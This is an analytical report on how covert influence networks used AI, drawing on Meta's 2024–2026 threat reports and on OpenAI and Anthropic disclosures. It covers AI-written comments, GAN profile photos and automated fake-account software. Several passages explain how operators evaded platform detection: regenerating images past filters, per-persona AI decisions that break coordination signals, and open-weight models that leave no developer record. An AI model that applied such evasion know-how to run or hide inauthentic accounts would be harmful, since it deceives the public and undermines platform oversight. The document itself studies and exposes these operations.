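# AI-generated content in influence networks: Meta's Adversarial Threat Report for the first quarter of 2025

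## What Meta reported in May 2025

Meta's twelve-page *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes three covert influence networks that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed in the first three months of 2025. The networks originated in China, Iran and Romania, respectively. In each, people used fake accounts to try to sway public debate. Meta's only finding about artificial intelligence was that some accounts in the Chinese network had profile photos that AI had probably produced. Meta did not report that AI wrote any of the networks' posts or comments, and it did not discuss how influence operations use AI in general.

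### What Meta looks for

Meta removed all three networks under its policy against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). The report defined CIB as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at the center, so real supporters who all post the same slogan would not qualify. Meta uses "network" to mean all the personal accounts, Groups, and Pages (the public profiles of organizations and media outlets on Facebook) that it attributes to one operation and removes together.

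Meta has since loosened the definition. It announced a simpler policy in December 2025, and its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy no longer requires that operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. False identities must still be central, and operators must still use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) follows the newer wording, but the older definition applied to the three networks here.

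Under either version, the rule applies to a ring of fake accounts whatever they post, even if it is true, and does not cover false statements by real people. Meta's stated reason is that the policy should apply regardless of ideology, so that people can trust the people and communities they deal with. The policy also suits Meta's method of finding these networks, behavioral detection, which spots fake accounts by how they act and connect and by the technical traces they leave. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes an automated system that looks for rapid friend requests, unusual posting patterns and accounts that act in step. In one case, the technical trace was a rare combination of website settings, which led Meta's investigators from sites aimed at the 2024 US election to an Iranian web designer who had run part of a network Meta removed in 2018.

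This makes the reports hard to use as evidence about AI. Meta can remove an account without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote its comments, so if Meta doesn't mention AI-written text, a network may still have used it.

Meta has published threat reports since 2017, when it exposed an operation linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. For each network, Meta describes the origin, the targets, the methods, how investigators found it, what they removed, how many accounts followed it and any spending on ads. An appendix sorts the evidence by the steps an operation goes through, from acquiring accounts and disguising them to engaging an audience. The reports include only selected cases, not all of Meta's enforcement. The May 2025 report was the last quarterly one. The next in Meta's list of threat reports is from December 2025, when the company moved to two a year.

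"AI uplift" means whatever AI adds to an operation's abilities, and people use the term for three separate things. AI can raise output, so that one person with a chatbot writes as many comments as a team. It can improve concealment by giving fake accounts a face, fluent grammar or a plausible life story. It can also increase the effect on an audience. A gain in one doesn't necessarily bring a gain in another, since an operation can write ten times as many comments without gaining any readers. Profile photos belong with concealment, and Meta's appendix lists them under "Disguising Assets".

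Meta gave the following figures for the three networks. The follower counts and spending are approximate.

| Origin | Facebook accounts | Pages | Groups | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 157 | 19 | 1 | 17 | 7,800 | 700 | None reported |
| Iran | 17 | 22 | 0 | 21 | 44,000 | 63,000 | $70 |
| Romania | 658 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 18,300 | 40 (35 in the appendix) | $177,000 |

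### China

The Chinese network had three clusters of fake accounts, which posed as locals in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. The operators posted their own material and reposted other people's, in English, Burmese, Mandarin and Japanese. In Myanmar, they called for an end to the conflict while criticizing the civil resistance and supporting the military junta. In Japan, they criticized the government and its military ties with the United States. In Taiwan, they accused politicians and military leaders of corruption. They also ran Pages there that claimed to publish anonymous submissions, which Meta considered a likely attempt to make the discussion look real.

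The same group ran an account farm to create more fake accounts. Meta acted against those separately, so the 157 Facebook accounts in the table are not all the accounts the group made. Automated systems had caught many of the network's accounts. Meta's investigators found the network through an internal inquiry into suspicious activity in the region, and connected it to two earlier China-based operations that Meta had reported in September 2022 and February 2024. They did not say who was paying for the network or that the Chinese government was involved.

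Meta mentioned AI in one sentence of the main text and one line of the appendix. It wrote that some of the accounts "used profile photos likely created using artificial intelligence", and added in the appendix "such as Generative Adversarial Networks (GAN)". A GAN pairs two neural networks: one produces images, the other tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The method predates chatbots, and Meta has tracked GAN profile photos, which show people who do not exist, since 2019. They suit fake accounts because, unlike stolen photos, they have no original owner whom a reverse image search might find.

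The finding is heavily hedged. Meta did not say how many accounts "some" covers or explain the basis for "likely". The mention of GANs looks like a stock phrase and deserves little weight, because the identical line describes an unrelated network in the appendix to Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* (2024). Taken at face value, the finding is that AI helped to disguise some accounts. Whether the disguise helped those accounts is unknown. Meta's systems detected many accounts in this network automatically, but Meta did not say whether those were the ones with AI-generated faces.

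### Iran

The Iranian network had the fewest accounts and by far the most followers. Its operators targeted Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey on Meta's apps, X, YouTube and their own websites. Many of the accounts posed as female journalists or pro-Palestinian activists. They posted in Azeri about the Paris Olympics, Israel's 2024 pager attacks and a boycott of American brands, and criticized the United States, President Biden and Israel's actions in Gaza. They added popular hashtags, such as #gaza and #starbucks, to join existing conversations. They also commented on their own posts, probably to make the posts look popular.

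Meta's investigation began after analysts at Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking hostile operations online, shared information about part of the activity. Meta then found "links" to Storm-2035, Microsoft's name for an Iranian influence operation that Microsoft and OpenAI had both reported on in August 2024. The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania* notes that Storm-2035 was known for writing political posts with generative AI, which is why the Azeri-language network comes up in discussions of AI-written comments. Meta reported that fake accounts posted comments, but it did not say that AI wrote them or mention AI anywhere else in its account of this network.

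The word "links" is also weak, because two operations can share a contractor or a server without using the same chatbot. The Hacker News' *Meta Disrupts Influence Ops* (2025) goes further than Meta did by attributing the activity to Storm-2035 outright. Meta also did not name an organization behind the network. In December 2025 Meta attributed a long-running family of Iranian operations to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group under US sanctions. That family included activity around the 2024 US election that Microsoft and OpenAI had reported, but Meta did not mention the Azeri-language network in that attribution.

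In May, Meta did not mention AI-written comments from the Azeri-language accounts, which is slight evidence that there were none. Meta evidently mentions such comments when it knows about them. Its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published three months earlier, reported them in a network from Ghana, and Meta reported them again in December 2025 in a network from India. But Meta relied on OpenAI for the information about the Ghanaian comments, and it cited no comparable evidence, in either direction, about the Azeri-language accounts.

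### Romania

The Romanian network originated in Romania and targeted Romanians. The country had annulled its 2024 presidential election after revelations of Russian interference, and it held the vote again in May 2025. Meta wrote that the operators posted about news, including elections, but it did not say which candidates they favored or name a sponsor.

This network had the most accounts of the three and was probably the most careful. The fake accounts posed as ordinary Romanians with an interest in sports, travel or local news. Many had matching profiles on other platforms, a practice called backstopping, so that anyone who looked up a commenter would find the same persona elsewhere. Meta's appendix lists six accounts on X, five on TikTok and two YouTube channels. The operators routed their traffic through proxy servers to hide their location. They used the accounts to manage Pages, send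 people to outside websites and comment under posts by politicians and news outlets. Meta's investigators found the network through an internal inquiry, after automated systems had disabled some of its accounts.

Meta reported no use of AI in this network, whether for photos, posts or comments. The report contains no evidence that would show whether chatbots or paid commenters wrote the political comments posted by the network's hundreds of fake locals. Paid commenters did this kind of work for years before chatbots existed. Meta said most of the comments got no engagement from authentic audiences.

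The network also spent about $177,000 on ads, mainly in US dollars. Bloomberg's *Covert Facebook Network Found Targeting Romanian Voters* (2024) had already covered outside research on 24 Facebook Pages in Romania that ran more than 3,600 political ads, attacking the pro-EU candidate Elena Lasconi and promoting far-right figures such as Călin Georgescu. Meta did not link those 24 Pages to the 14 it removed.

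### How the AI finding grew in the press

Some of the coverage overstated the AI finding. Apostol (2025), in *Meta Disrupts Major Influence Operations Targeting Romania, Azerbaijan, Taiwan via Facebook, TikTok*, wrote that the operations used "AI-generated content", as if this applied to all of them and to what they posted. SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* described the photos as "AI-generated personas" and attributed to Meta a statement that the campaigns reflected increasing use of generative AI. Meta made no such statement in the report. Nor does the statement appear in The Record's article, which SC Media credited for the story and which says only that some profiles likely used AI-generated photos. Meta's own announcement of 29 May, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), discusses the company's use of language models to moderate content and does not mention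 AI in the three networks.

The Hacker News and Apostol also misreported the follower counts. Both gave a single Romanian Page about 18,300 followers, but that is the number of accounts that followed at least one of the 14 Pages.

### Followers and authentic audiences

Meta says it removed all three networks before they could build authentic audiences, meaning followings of real people outside the operation. If hardly any real people were paying attention, whatever AI contributed cannot have had much effect on the public. But the evidence Meta published for its claim is uneven.

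The claim is easy to believe for the Chinese network, whose 19 Pages had only about 7,800 followers in total and whose one Group had about 25 members. It is harder to believe for the Iranian network, which seems to have had an audience. About 44,000 accounts followed its Pages, and about 63,000 followed the 21 Instagram accounts Meta removed, an average of at least 3,000 followers per account.

The Iranian network's followers may not have been a real audience. Operators can buy followers, and Meta has made this argument about other networks, with evidence. The Instagram accounts of the Ghanaian network had about 880,000 followers, but the vast majority were outside Ghana, the country the operators were trying to influence. Meta reached the same conclusion about a network aimed at Moldova, whose roughly 335,000 Instagram followers were mostly outside that country. Investigators also linked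 that network to people behind a service that sold fake likes and followers. Meta offered no such explanation for the Iranian network. Fake followers would fit with operators who were already applauding their own posts, but Meta did not say where the followers were or whether they were real, so they could be bots, people in a third country, or people in Baku.

Meta used nearly the same sentence for every network in its previous report, from the Ghanaian one down to a Chinese network with about 100 Instagram followers, so the wording doesn't help readers interpret the claim. The claim must rest on unpublished Meta data rather than on follower counts.

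Follower counts can also make an operation look smaller than it was, as with the Romanian network, because ads reach people who do not follow the Page behind them. The network spent $177,000 on ads, more than Meta reported for any other network in this report, the one before or the one after. Fortune (2023) reported that ads by the Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and his party earned Meta only about $15,000, and people saw them millions of times. The Romanian operators spent almost twelve times as much. This comparison can't be used to estimate how many people saw the Romanian ads, because prices vary between countries and years and Meta did not say what the ads were about, but it is hard to see how that much advertising could have reached only a handful of people.

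Meta could fairly reply that someone who scrolls past an ad has not joined an audience. Its claim would then mean only that the network won few loyal followers, and a great many Romanians may still have seen its material. The finding that most comments drew no authentic engagement does not rule this out, because it does not cover the ads or the remaining comments, and people read comments without reacting to them.

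The report doesn't include data on how many real people saw the posts and ads, where they lived, or how many of them responded, which would help a lot to settle the question. Outsiders would also struggle to work this out from Facebook's public ad library, because Meta's appendix gives the number of Romanian Pages but not their names.

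## What AI developers' records show about generated comments

A company that runs a chatbot is more likely than Meta to know whether AI wrote a comment, because it has both the operator's instructions and the chatbot's replies. The most direct public evidence of AI-written comments therefore comes from AI developers, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What a developer can see

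People running an influence operation first get internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, then produce content, and then publish it. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that they mostly use AI in the middle stage, to produce content. The AI developer can see this drafting, while a platform such as Facebook sees the accounts and the finished posts, and receives a comment as plain text whether a person or a model wrote it.

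Prompts can reveal details of an operation that its published comments don't show. OpenAI banned one group of users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments in English and told the model to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Readers on Facebook or LinkedIn would have seen only the English comments. In another case, fake accounts on X replied to associates of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with accusations of corruption. The operators had generated stock criticism to post as replies, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had shown the model the posts they were answering.

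Platforms can also learn from the comments' text. In a network that posted thousands of tweets praising Rwanda's ruling party, OpenAI noticed that there are only so many ways to word a short message, so AI comments in a large batch resemble one another. But this is stronger evidence of coordination than of AI, since people working from a script also write similar comments.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company often sees an operation while people are still building it, but that its visibility "ends once it's live". To find out what happened next, investigators have to search for the generated text online. The evidence is strongest when they find the same words in a published post.

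### Storm-2035 in 2024

In August 2024, Microsoft exposed several websites that it attributed to the Iranian operation Storm-2035. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to look for ChatGPT accounts behind the sites. A week later it published *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), which described two lines of work.

In one, the operators generated articles, typically 700 to 900 words long, for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. In the other, they generated short comments in English and Spanish and posted them from about a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives; one used the hashtag #DumpKamala and another #DumpTrump. The main subjects were Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympics and the US election. The operators also mixed in posts about beauty and fashion, possibly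 to make the accounts look normal.

To write some of the comments, the operators asked ChatGPT to reword what other social media users had written. This was presumably an easy way to sound local, since a real person had already supplied the opinion and tone. The operators also asked for tips on getting more engagement. One asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, but OpenAI never found that article online.

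The operation had little impact. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people shared the articles on social media. It put the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 so that researchers could use public evidence to compare operations as they found them.

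| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

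The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works better for operations that try to go viral than for others. At the low end, an operation's category also depends on where it posts. As OpenAI applies the scale, an operation that nobody reads can still be in Category 2 if it posts on two platforms.

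### Storm-2035 after the first ban

OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025) describes the operators' return with five more ChatGPT accounts, which produced tweets and articles for outlets connected to Storm-2035. The operator of one account also generated content for a website linked to the International Union of Virtual Media, the sanctioned Iranian propaganda group. That operator seems to have reworded the AI's articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection.

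In June 2025, days after Meta's report, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described another return. This time the operators wrote their prompts in Persian and asked for tweets in English or Spanish, usually about a dozen at once. Accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then posted them on X. Many had profile pictures of young women with a phone or another object covering their faces, and some of the pictures seem to have come from Pinterest. One account that normally posted in English about Scotland switched to Spanish, probably through operator error.

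A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI put the operation in Category 1, down from Category 2 in 2024, because it found the operators' comments only on X. In 2024 they had also used websites and Instagram. Real people ignored the operation in both years, so the lower category doesn't mean that its comments had become less persuasive.

The accounts also kept posting after losing ChatGPT. O'Connor (2026), in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, followed four of the X accounts OpenAI had cited, all claiming to belong to young people in Belfast. All four dated from 16 August 2024, the day OpenAI announced its first ban. By 4 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI's June report, they had posted 5,405 times. O'Connor thought AI might have written posts like these but had no prompts to check. The most popular post, a picture of a protest in Italy, got 137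 replies, reposts and likes in total.

These accounts were among at least 62 on X, Instagram and Bluesky that *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) connected to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Jerusalem Post reported that the X accounts had produced 59,403 original posts and "potentially reached millions of users". This is compatible with OpenAI's finding. If every post had got the 150 to 350 views that OpenAI considered typical, the total would be about 9 to 21 million views, many of them probably from the same people. An operation can therefore get many views without a single successful post, and text that takes little effort to produce makes this easier. Nobody has published how many of the 59,403 posts AI wrote.

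### What Meta's "links" establish

Meta did not say what the "links" between the Azeri-language network and Storm-2035 were. A real link can be as small as one shared account: OpenAI found that a single ChatGPT account had served two Iranian operations. OpenAI called that overlap small and said it suggested a relationship "at least on the operator level".

Even with a firm link, showing that AI wrote the Azeri comments would require evidence that the people behind the Azeri-language network used a chatbot for that work and that its text appeared in the posts Meta removed. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published evidence of either. OpenAI's case studies of Storm-2035 mention generated text in English, Spanish and French, but none in Azeri. OpenAI also thought that the operators had made more effort by 2025 to keep their lines of work separate, so what they did in one is weak evidence of what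 they did in another.

It is still plausible that Iran's operators used AI. They had the accounts and were in the habit of using it, and both groups relied on popular but irrelevant hashtags to get noticed. But Iran has millions of native Azeri speakers, so the operators had less need of a chatbot for Azeri than for Spanish.

### Ghana

The evidence is stronger for the Ghanaian network. It promoted a fictitious youth movement called Empowering Ghana, which supported Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia in the December 2024 presidential election. OpenAI was the source of Meta's finding that AI wrote the comments, and its tip had also led Meta to the network.

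OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) reports that the operators would ask ChatGPT for a set of comments, for example 30 short ones praising one of Bawumia's policies. A single account would then post all 30 under one of the movement's own posts on Instagram or X. OpenAI had the original sets, and in some cases it found all 30 comments from a set under the same post. Many of the movement's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so OpenAI estimated that real people had probably written at most two of the comments on each. Meta found "no to minimal engagement among authentic audiences" in its own data.

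AI clearly increased output in this operation. It did little to hide the operation, because anyone who opened the comments would have seen 30 supportive comments from the same account. It also didn't visibly increase the audience. OpenAI found that 54% of the movement's roughly 900,000 Instagram followers also followed one account about Australian legislation, which supports Meta's view that the following was fake. On X, the movement had 1,535 followers, and its tweets typically got engagements in the single or low double digits. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

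### AI that decides when to comment

A month before Meta's May report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial service that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views, then used Claude to decide whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post by another user. Claude also wrote the replies in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the pictures.

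This could matter for Meta's detection method, because a model that decides separately for each persona might keep the accounts from acting in unison. Anthropic did not report whether this worked.

Anthropic reported that the accounts "engaged with" tens of thousands of real ones, but we can't tell from this figure how many people answered or even noticed. None of the content went viral. According to Anthropic, the operator was aiming for long-term engagement instead, which the Breakout Scale measures badly.

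By 2026 people were also using Claude to build software for running fake accounts. Anthropic found that a Turkish technology company had used it to develop a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before deploying them. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister. Anthropic rated this operation Category 2 as well.

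### Limits of developers' evidence

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use ChatGPT while making its videos with other companies' AI tools. Operators can also switch tools after a ban. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off a large commenting operation that mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan (OpenAI did not connect it to Storm-2035). The accounts OpenAI had identified went quiet for weeks, and some resumed posting in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

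Open-weight models leave a bigger gap in these records. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, so its developer never receives the prompts. An operation that did all its writing this way would leave nothing in any developer's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that monitored social media. According to the code, the tool used Meta's own open-weight Llama model for its analysis. OpenAI knew about this only because the users asked ChatGPT about the code, and it could not tell whether they ever ran the tool.

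Evidence about reach is weaker still. Developers can't see whether someone sent a private message, and they rely mostly on public counts of followers, views and likes, which operators can inflate. Developers also have an interest in reporting that misuse of their products achieved little. When they ban an operation early, the ban may partly explain its low engagement. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it had stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

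OpenAI found an operator, probably Chinese, who generated English comments attacking a dissident and Spanish articles criticizing the United States. It saw no evidence of significant engagement with the comments, but newspapers and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, at least one of them as sponsored content. OpenAI rated the operation Category 4 because those outlets are widely read, though it couldn't establish how many people had read the articles.

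## How Meta's assessment of AI changed from 2024 to 2026

Meta gave a general assessment of what AI does for influence operations in May, August and December 2024, and again in December 2025 and August 2026. The May 2025 report did not include one. Over those two years, Meta went from listing examples of AI use to calling AI nearly standard in influence operations, but it maintained throughout that its detection still worked.

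### 2024: "incremental" gains

In May 2024, Meta's security staff wrote in *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) that they had "not seen novel GenAI-driven tactics that would impede our ability to disrupt" the networks using them. They had seen AI-generated photos and other images, video newsreaders and text. Their judgement covers only whether AI helps the networks hide from Meta. An AI-generated face can fool Facebook's users without fooling Meta's investigators, who look at how the account behaves.

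One example was a network of 510 Facebook accounts that Meta linked to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and they commented on the Pages of news organizations and public figures, including US lawmakers. Franklin and colleagues thought AI had probably written some of the comments. Many had nothing to do with the posts they appeared under, and real users often replied that they were propaganda. The network seems to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam, but only about 500 accounts followed its Pages.

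AI may have saved STOIC's operators some writing, but it didn't make them persuasive or hide them well. Meta's automated systems had disabled a large share of the accounts before its investigators got involved. They started only after the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, had exposed related accounts on X.

Three months later, Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Adversarial Threat Report* that AI gave operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" and had not stopped Meta from disrupting them. They gave no productivity figures, such as how many posts an operator could produce with and without AI, so "incremental" is best read as the investigators' impression from the cases they had handled.

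One of those cases was a Russian network that ran fictitious news sites. The sites published many stories, which Meta thought were AI summaries of real articles from outlets such as Fox News and Deutsche Welle. The network also posted videos with AI newsreaders on YouTube and often used GAN-generated photos for its invented journalists. Despite this output, about 300 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 1,800 followed its Instagram accounts.

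Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation known for copying real news sites, came closer to testing concealment because it used AI to get around Meta's automated checks. A system that recognizes previously blocked images will miss new ones, so the operators kept generating them. For example, they submitted the same French ad about wine and stress several times, each time with a different and probably AI-generated picture of a wine glass. Meta blocked the ad before anyone saw it. This supports Meta's view, although Doppelganger was careless. Its AI images had obvious defects, and its operators often forgot to include the link that a post told people to click.

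In December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reviewed the year's elections in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*. He repeated that covert networks had made only incremental gains. He also put AI's share of fact-checked misinformation at less than 1%, a figure that sounds like a measurement of AI's role.

The figure is correct but narrow. It covers major elections in the United States, India, the European Union and elsewhere, and measures ratings of AI content about elections, politics and social topics as a share of all fact-checked misinformation, including misinformation on other subjects. It is also weak evidence about covert networks, because fact-checkers look for false claims, and a fake account that praises a candidate in AI-written prose may not make any.

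Clegg concluded that the impact of AI was "modest and limited in scope". This was the closest Meta came in 2024 to judging AI's effect on the public, but his evidence covered the amount of AI content, not how people responded to it.

### February and May 2025: cases without a general judgement

The next two reports described AI use in particular networks and drew no general conclusion. In February 2025, Meta reported on a network from Benin that mainly targeted France, where it criticized President Macron and supported Marine Le Pen. At first, real people in Benin used their own accounts to run Pages that posed as French. After Meta took these down, the operators switched to fake and compromised accounts and hid their location with proxy servers and Tor, an anonymity network. The campaign also broke up words to get past automated filters, used profile photos that were probably AI-generated,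 and posted images that looked AI-generated.

This network used AI as one of several disguises, and Meta kept finding its new accounts. About 18,000 accounts followed the Pages. A separate Page aimed at the United States promoted a copy of Kamala Harris's campaign website and had one follower when Meta removed it. Meta traced the operation to Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin that was probably working for a client.

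The only AI finding in the May 2025 report, the AI-generated profile photos in the Chinese network, is consistent with Meta's 2024 judgement that AI brings only incremental gains, because the technique was old and Meta caught the network anyway. But Meta did not repeat that judgement in 2025, and the finding is not enough to test it, since Meta did not say whether the photos helped the accounts stay up longer. The 2024 documents are therefore the right source for that view.

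### December 2025: more use, no "step change"

In December 2025, Meta described a shift from rare, ad hoc use of AI to "many of the adversarial networks we disrupt at least testing" it. Its position on concealment had hardly changed. It had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in the ability to evade its detection.

Meta now sounded more impressed than in 2024 by what operations could produce with AI. It wrote that operations that once needed cartoonists, graphic designers, writers and translators could do the same work with well-crafted prompts. It had not seen this make them more successful, which it attributed to still catching such operations early.

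That reason makes Meta's judgement about effect depend on its judgement about detection. Meta found that operations using AI rarely lasted long enough on its apps to show how effective they could be, not that AI-written material fails to engage people. If a network went unnoticed for a year, Meta's reasoning would give no grounds for expecting it to fail.

Meta also conceded that AI can help deceivers avoid detection by ordinary people. Bad grammar and odd phrasing used to expose foreign operators, but AI translation removes these clues. Meta expected this to help most when the deceiver deals directly with a victim, as in scams.

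Its main example was a network in India that targeted people there. The operators used AI to write biographies and generate profile pictures for their fake accounts, and then to produce images, captions and comments. They also posted about hobbies, studies and daily life to make the accounts pass for ordinary users. A separate cluster of fake accounts boosted the main ones. Meta removed 59 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages and 152 Instagram accounts. About 102,100 accounts followed the Pages and about 74,400 followed the Instagram accounts.

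This network used AI for far more tasks than the Chinese network in the May report, and it had a much larger following, though the two facts may be unrelated. Meta did not say whether the followers were real or how much engagement the AI comments got. It also reported a Polish network that had about 49,000 Page followers, and did not mention AI in that case.

### March 2026: the Pakistani network

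Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in March 2026, covers influence networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. One network, which Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's media wing, Inter-Services Public Relations, used AI at almost every stage. The network's fake accounts posed as journalists and activists from the Pakistani province of Balochistan. They promoted national unity and the central government, and were meant to look like a local grassroots movement.

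The operators used AI tools to pick potential targets. They used language models to write posts, comments and web pages in polished English and Urdu, and video generators to create realistic "journalists" who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages. They also seem to have posted AI-generated comments outside the network, praising the government and criticizing its rivals. But they stole photos of real people in regional dress for many of the profile pictures, presumably because real photos from the region suited them better than generated ones.

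Meta thought the video interviews might have taken considerable resources to produce without AI, so AI may have helped the network produce more content. The fluent Urdu and invented interviewers could also have made the accounts more convincing, but Meta published no engagement figures to confirm this. The network had 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, with about 64,000 Page followers. Meta began investigating after another company shared information.

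An Iranian network in the same report gave its main personas, among them an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, detailed life stories and several high-quality AI-generated profile pictures. A larger ring of simpler accounts liked and commented on their posts. Despite this effort, Meta described engagement from real communities as negligible. It removed 294 Instagram accounts, which together had about 41,000 followers. When the operators came back, they gave up on elaborate personas and made new accounts that did almost nothing but comment.

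### August 2026: AI in every network

By August 2026 Meta was calling AI-generated content "a near-standard component" of influence operations. It had identified generative AI in every network in that month's report, with uses ranging from simple profile photos to automated production of text, images and video.

The biggest technical change was in automation. An Israel-based company, probably working for several clients, connected its fake accounts to an AI company's application programming interface (API), which let its software request comments from a language model without anyone typing into a chatbot. The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments on the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular and help them spread.

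Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network had criticized candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, spread anti-immigrant messages in Britain and Australia, and targeted the New York mayoral campaign with a small cluster of bots. Its Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, but Meta did not say how many of those followers were real or whether the comments had increased the posts' reach.

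This Israeli network's comments were "contextually relevant", while STOIC's in 2024 had often been irrelevant to the posts above them. The Ghanaian operators had asked ChatGPT for comments in batches, whereas this network used software to request them. Both differences increase output and probably make the comments look more natural. But the network posted its comments mainly under its own content, so they faced fewer hostile readers than STOIC's did. We can't tell whether they would have done better under a senator's post.

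Meta also described personas built entirely with AI. A Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with fictitious analysts and former officials. The same AI-generated people appeared in profile photos and in videos speaking to the camera, and the operators placed research papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites. This was among the most elaborate uses of AI that Meta has reported. About 200 accounts followed the network's Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. In the same report, a network run from France and Spain had about 184,200 Page followers. Meta said that network built its audience with patriotic ads before slipping political posts into people's feeds, and mentioned no specific use of AI.

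#### The Iranian network aimed at the United States

An Iranian network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts was the best candidate for an AI-assisted operation with a real audience. Its operators posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and ran political meme accounts. They posted anti-Republican memes and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and tagged journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram accounts.

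Meta spoke more openly about this network's reach to the press than in its report. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, Meta estimated that the campaign had "moderate" reach, and a spokesperson said that it got "meaningful but limited" engagement. State-backed campaigns usually get little reach or engagement. None of the targeted journalists or politicians agreed to collaborate.

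This operation reached people, but it is weak evidence that AI helped it do so. Meta wrote only that AI had generated "some" of the content. Political meme accounts can attract followers without AI, and Meta did not compare the AI-generated memes with the others. An Axios headline called it an "AI operation", which makes AI sound more central than Meta's description does.

### Counting the networks

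The table shows how many newly reported networks in each report used AI in some way, according to Meta. It excludes updates on operations Meta had already removed.

| Report | New networks | Networks with AI use | What AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3 | 2 | Profile photos, images, comments |
| May 2025 | 3 | 1 | Profile photos |
| December 2025 | 7 | 1 | Profile photos, biographies, images, captions, comments |
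| March 2026 | 6 | 3 | Profile photos, branding, articles, comments, video |
| August 2026 | 12 | 12 (8 in the individual descriptions) | All of these, plus automated commenting |

Meta chose which cases to publish, so these counts don't measure how often influence networks use AI. In March 2026 Meta said that it aimed to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts, so the later reports may leave out fewer cases. The March 2026 report covers one quarter of removals, while the August report covers roughly half a year.

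Meta's descriptions of individual networks also mention AI less often than its general statements suggest. In December 2025 it wrote that many networks were at least testing AI, but it mentioned AI in only one of seven descriptions. In August 2026 it wrote that every network used AI, but it mentioned AI in only eight of twelve. The fairest comparison is therefore between one in seven in December and eight in twelve in August.

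Meta noted AI in four of six new networks in May 2024 and in five of six in August 2024. If GAN profile photos count, AI use was already close to universal two years before Meta said so. But as far as Meta reported, most of those networks used AI only for profile photos. Excluding such networks, the count is two of six in each 2024 report, none of three in May 2025, and all eight in August 2026. These numbers are small, but they support Meta's claim that AI use has spread, and they suggest that it spread mainly from profile photos to other uses.

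### What Meta says has not changed

Meta's view of its own defenses was nearly the same in August 2026 as in May 2024. Meta wrote that behavioral detection "remain[s] effective" and that it had identified the latest networks that way. It added that people, technology and organization still limit how far operators can automate their work. However, information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute network, as it had to the Ghanaian one. It is also impossible to tell from the networks Meta catches how many it misses.

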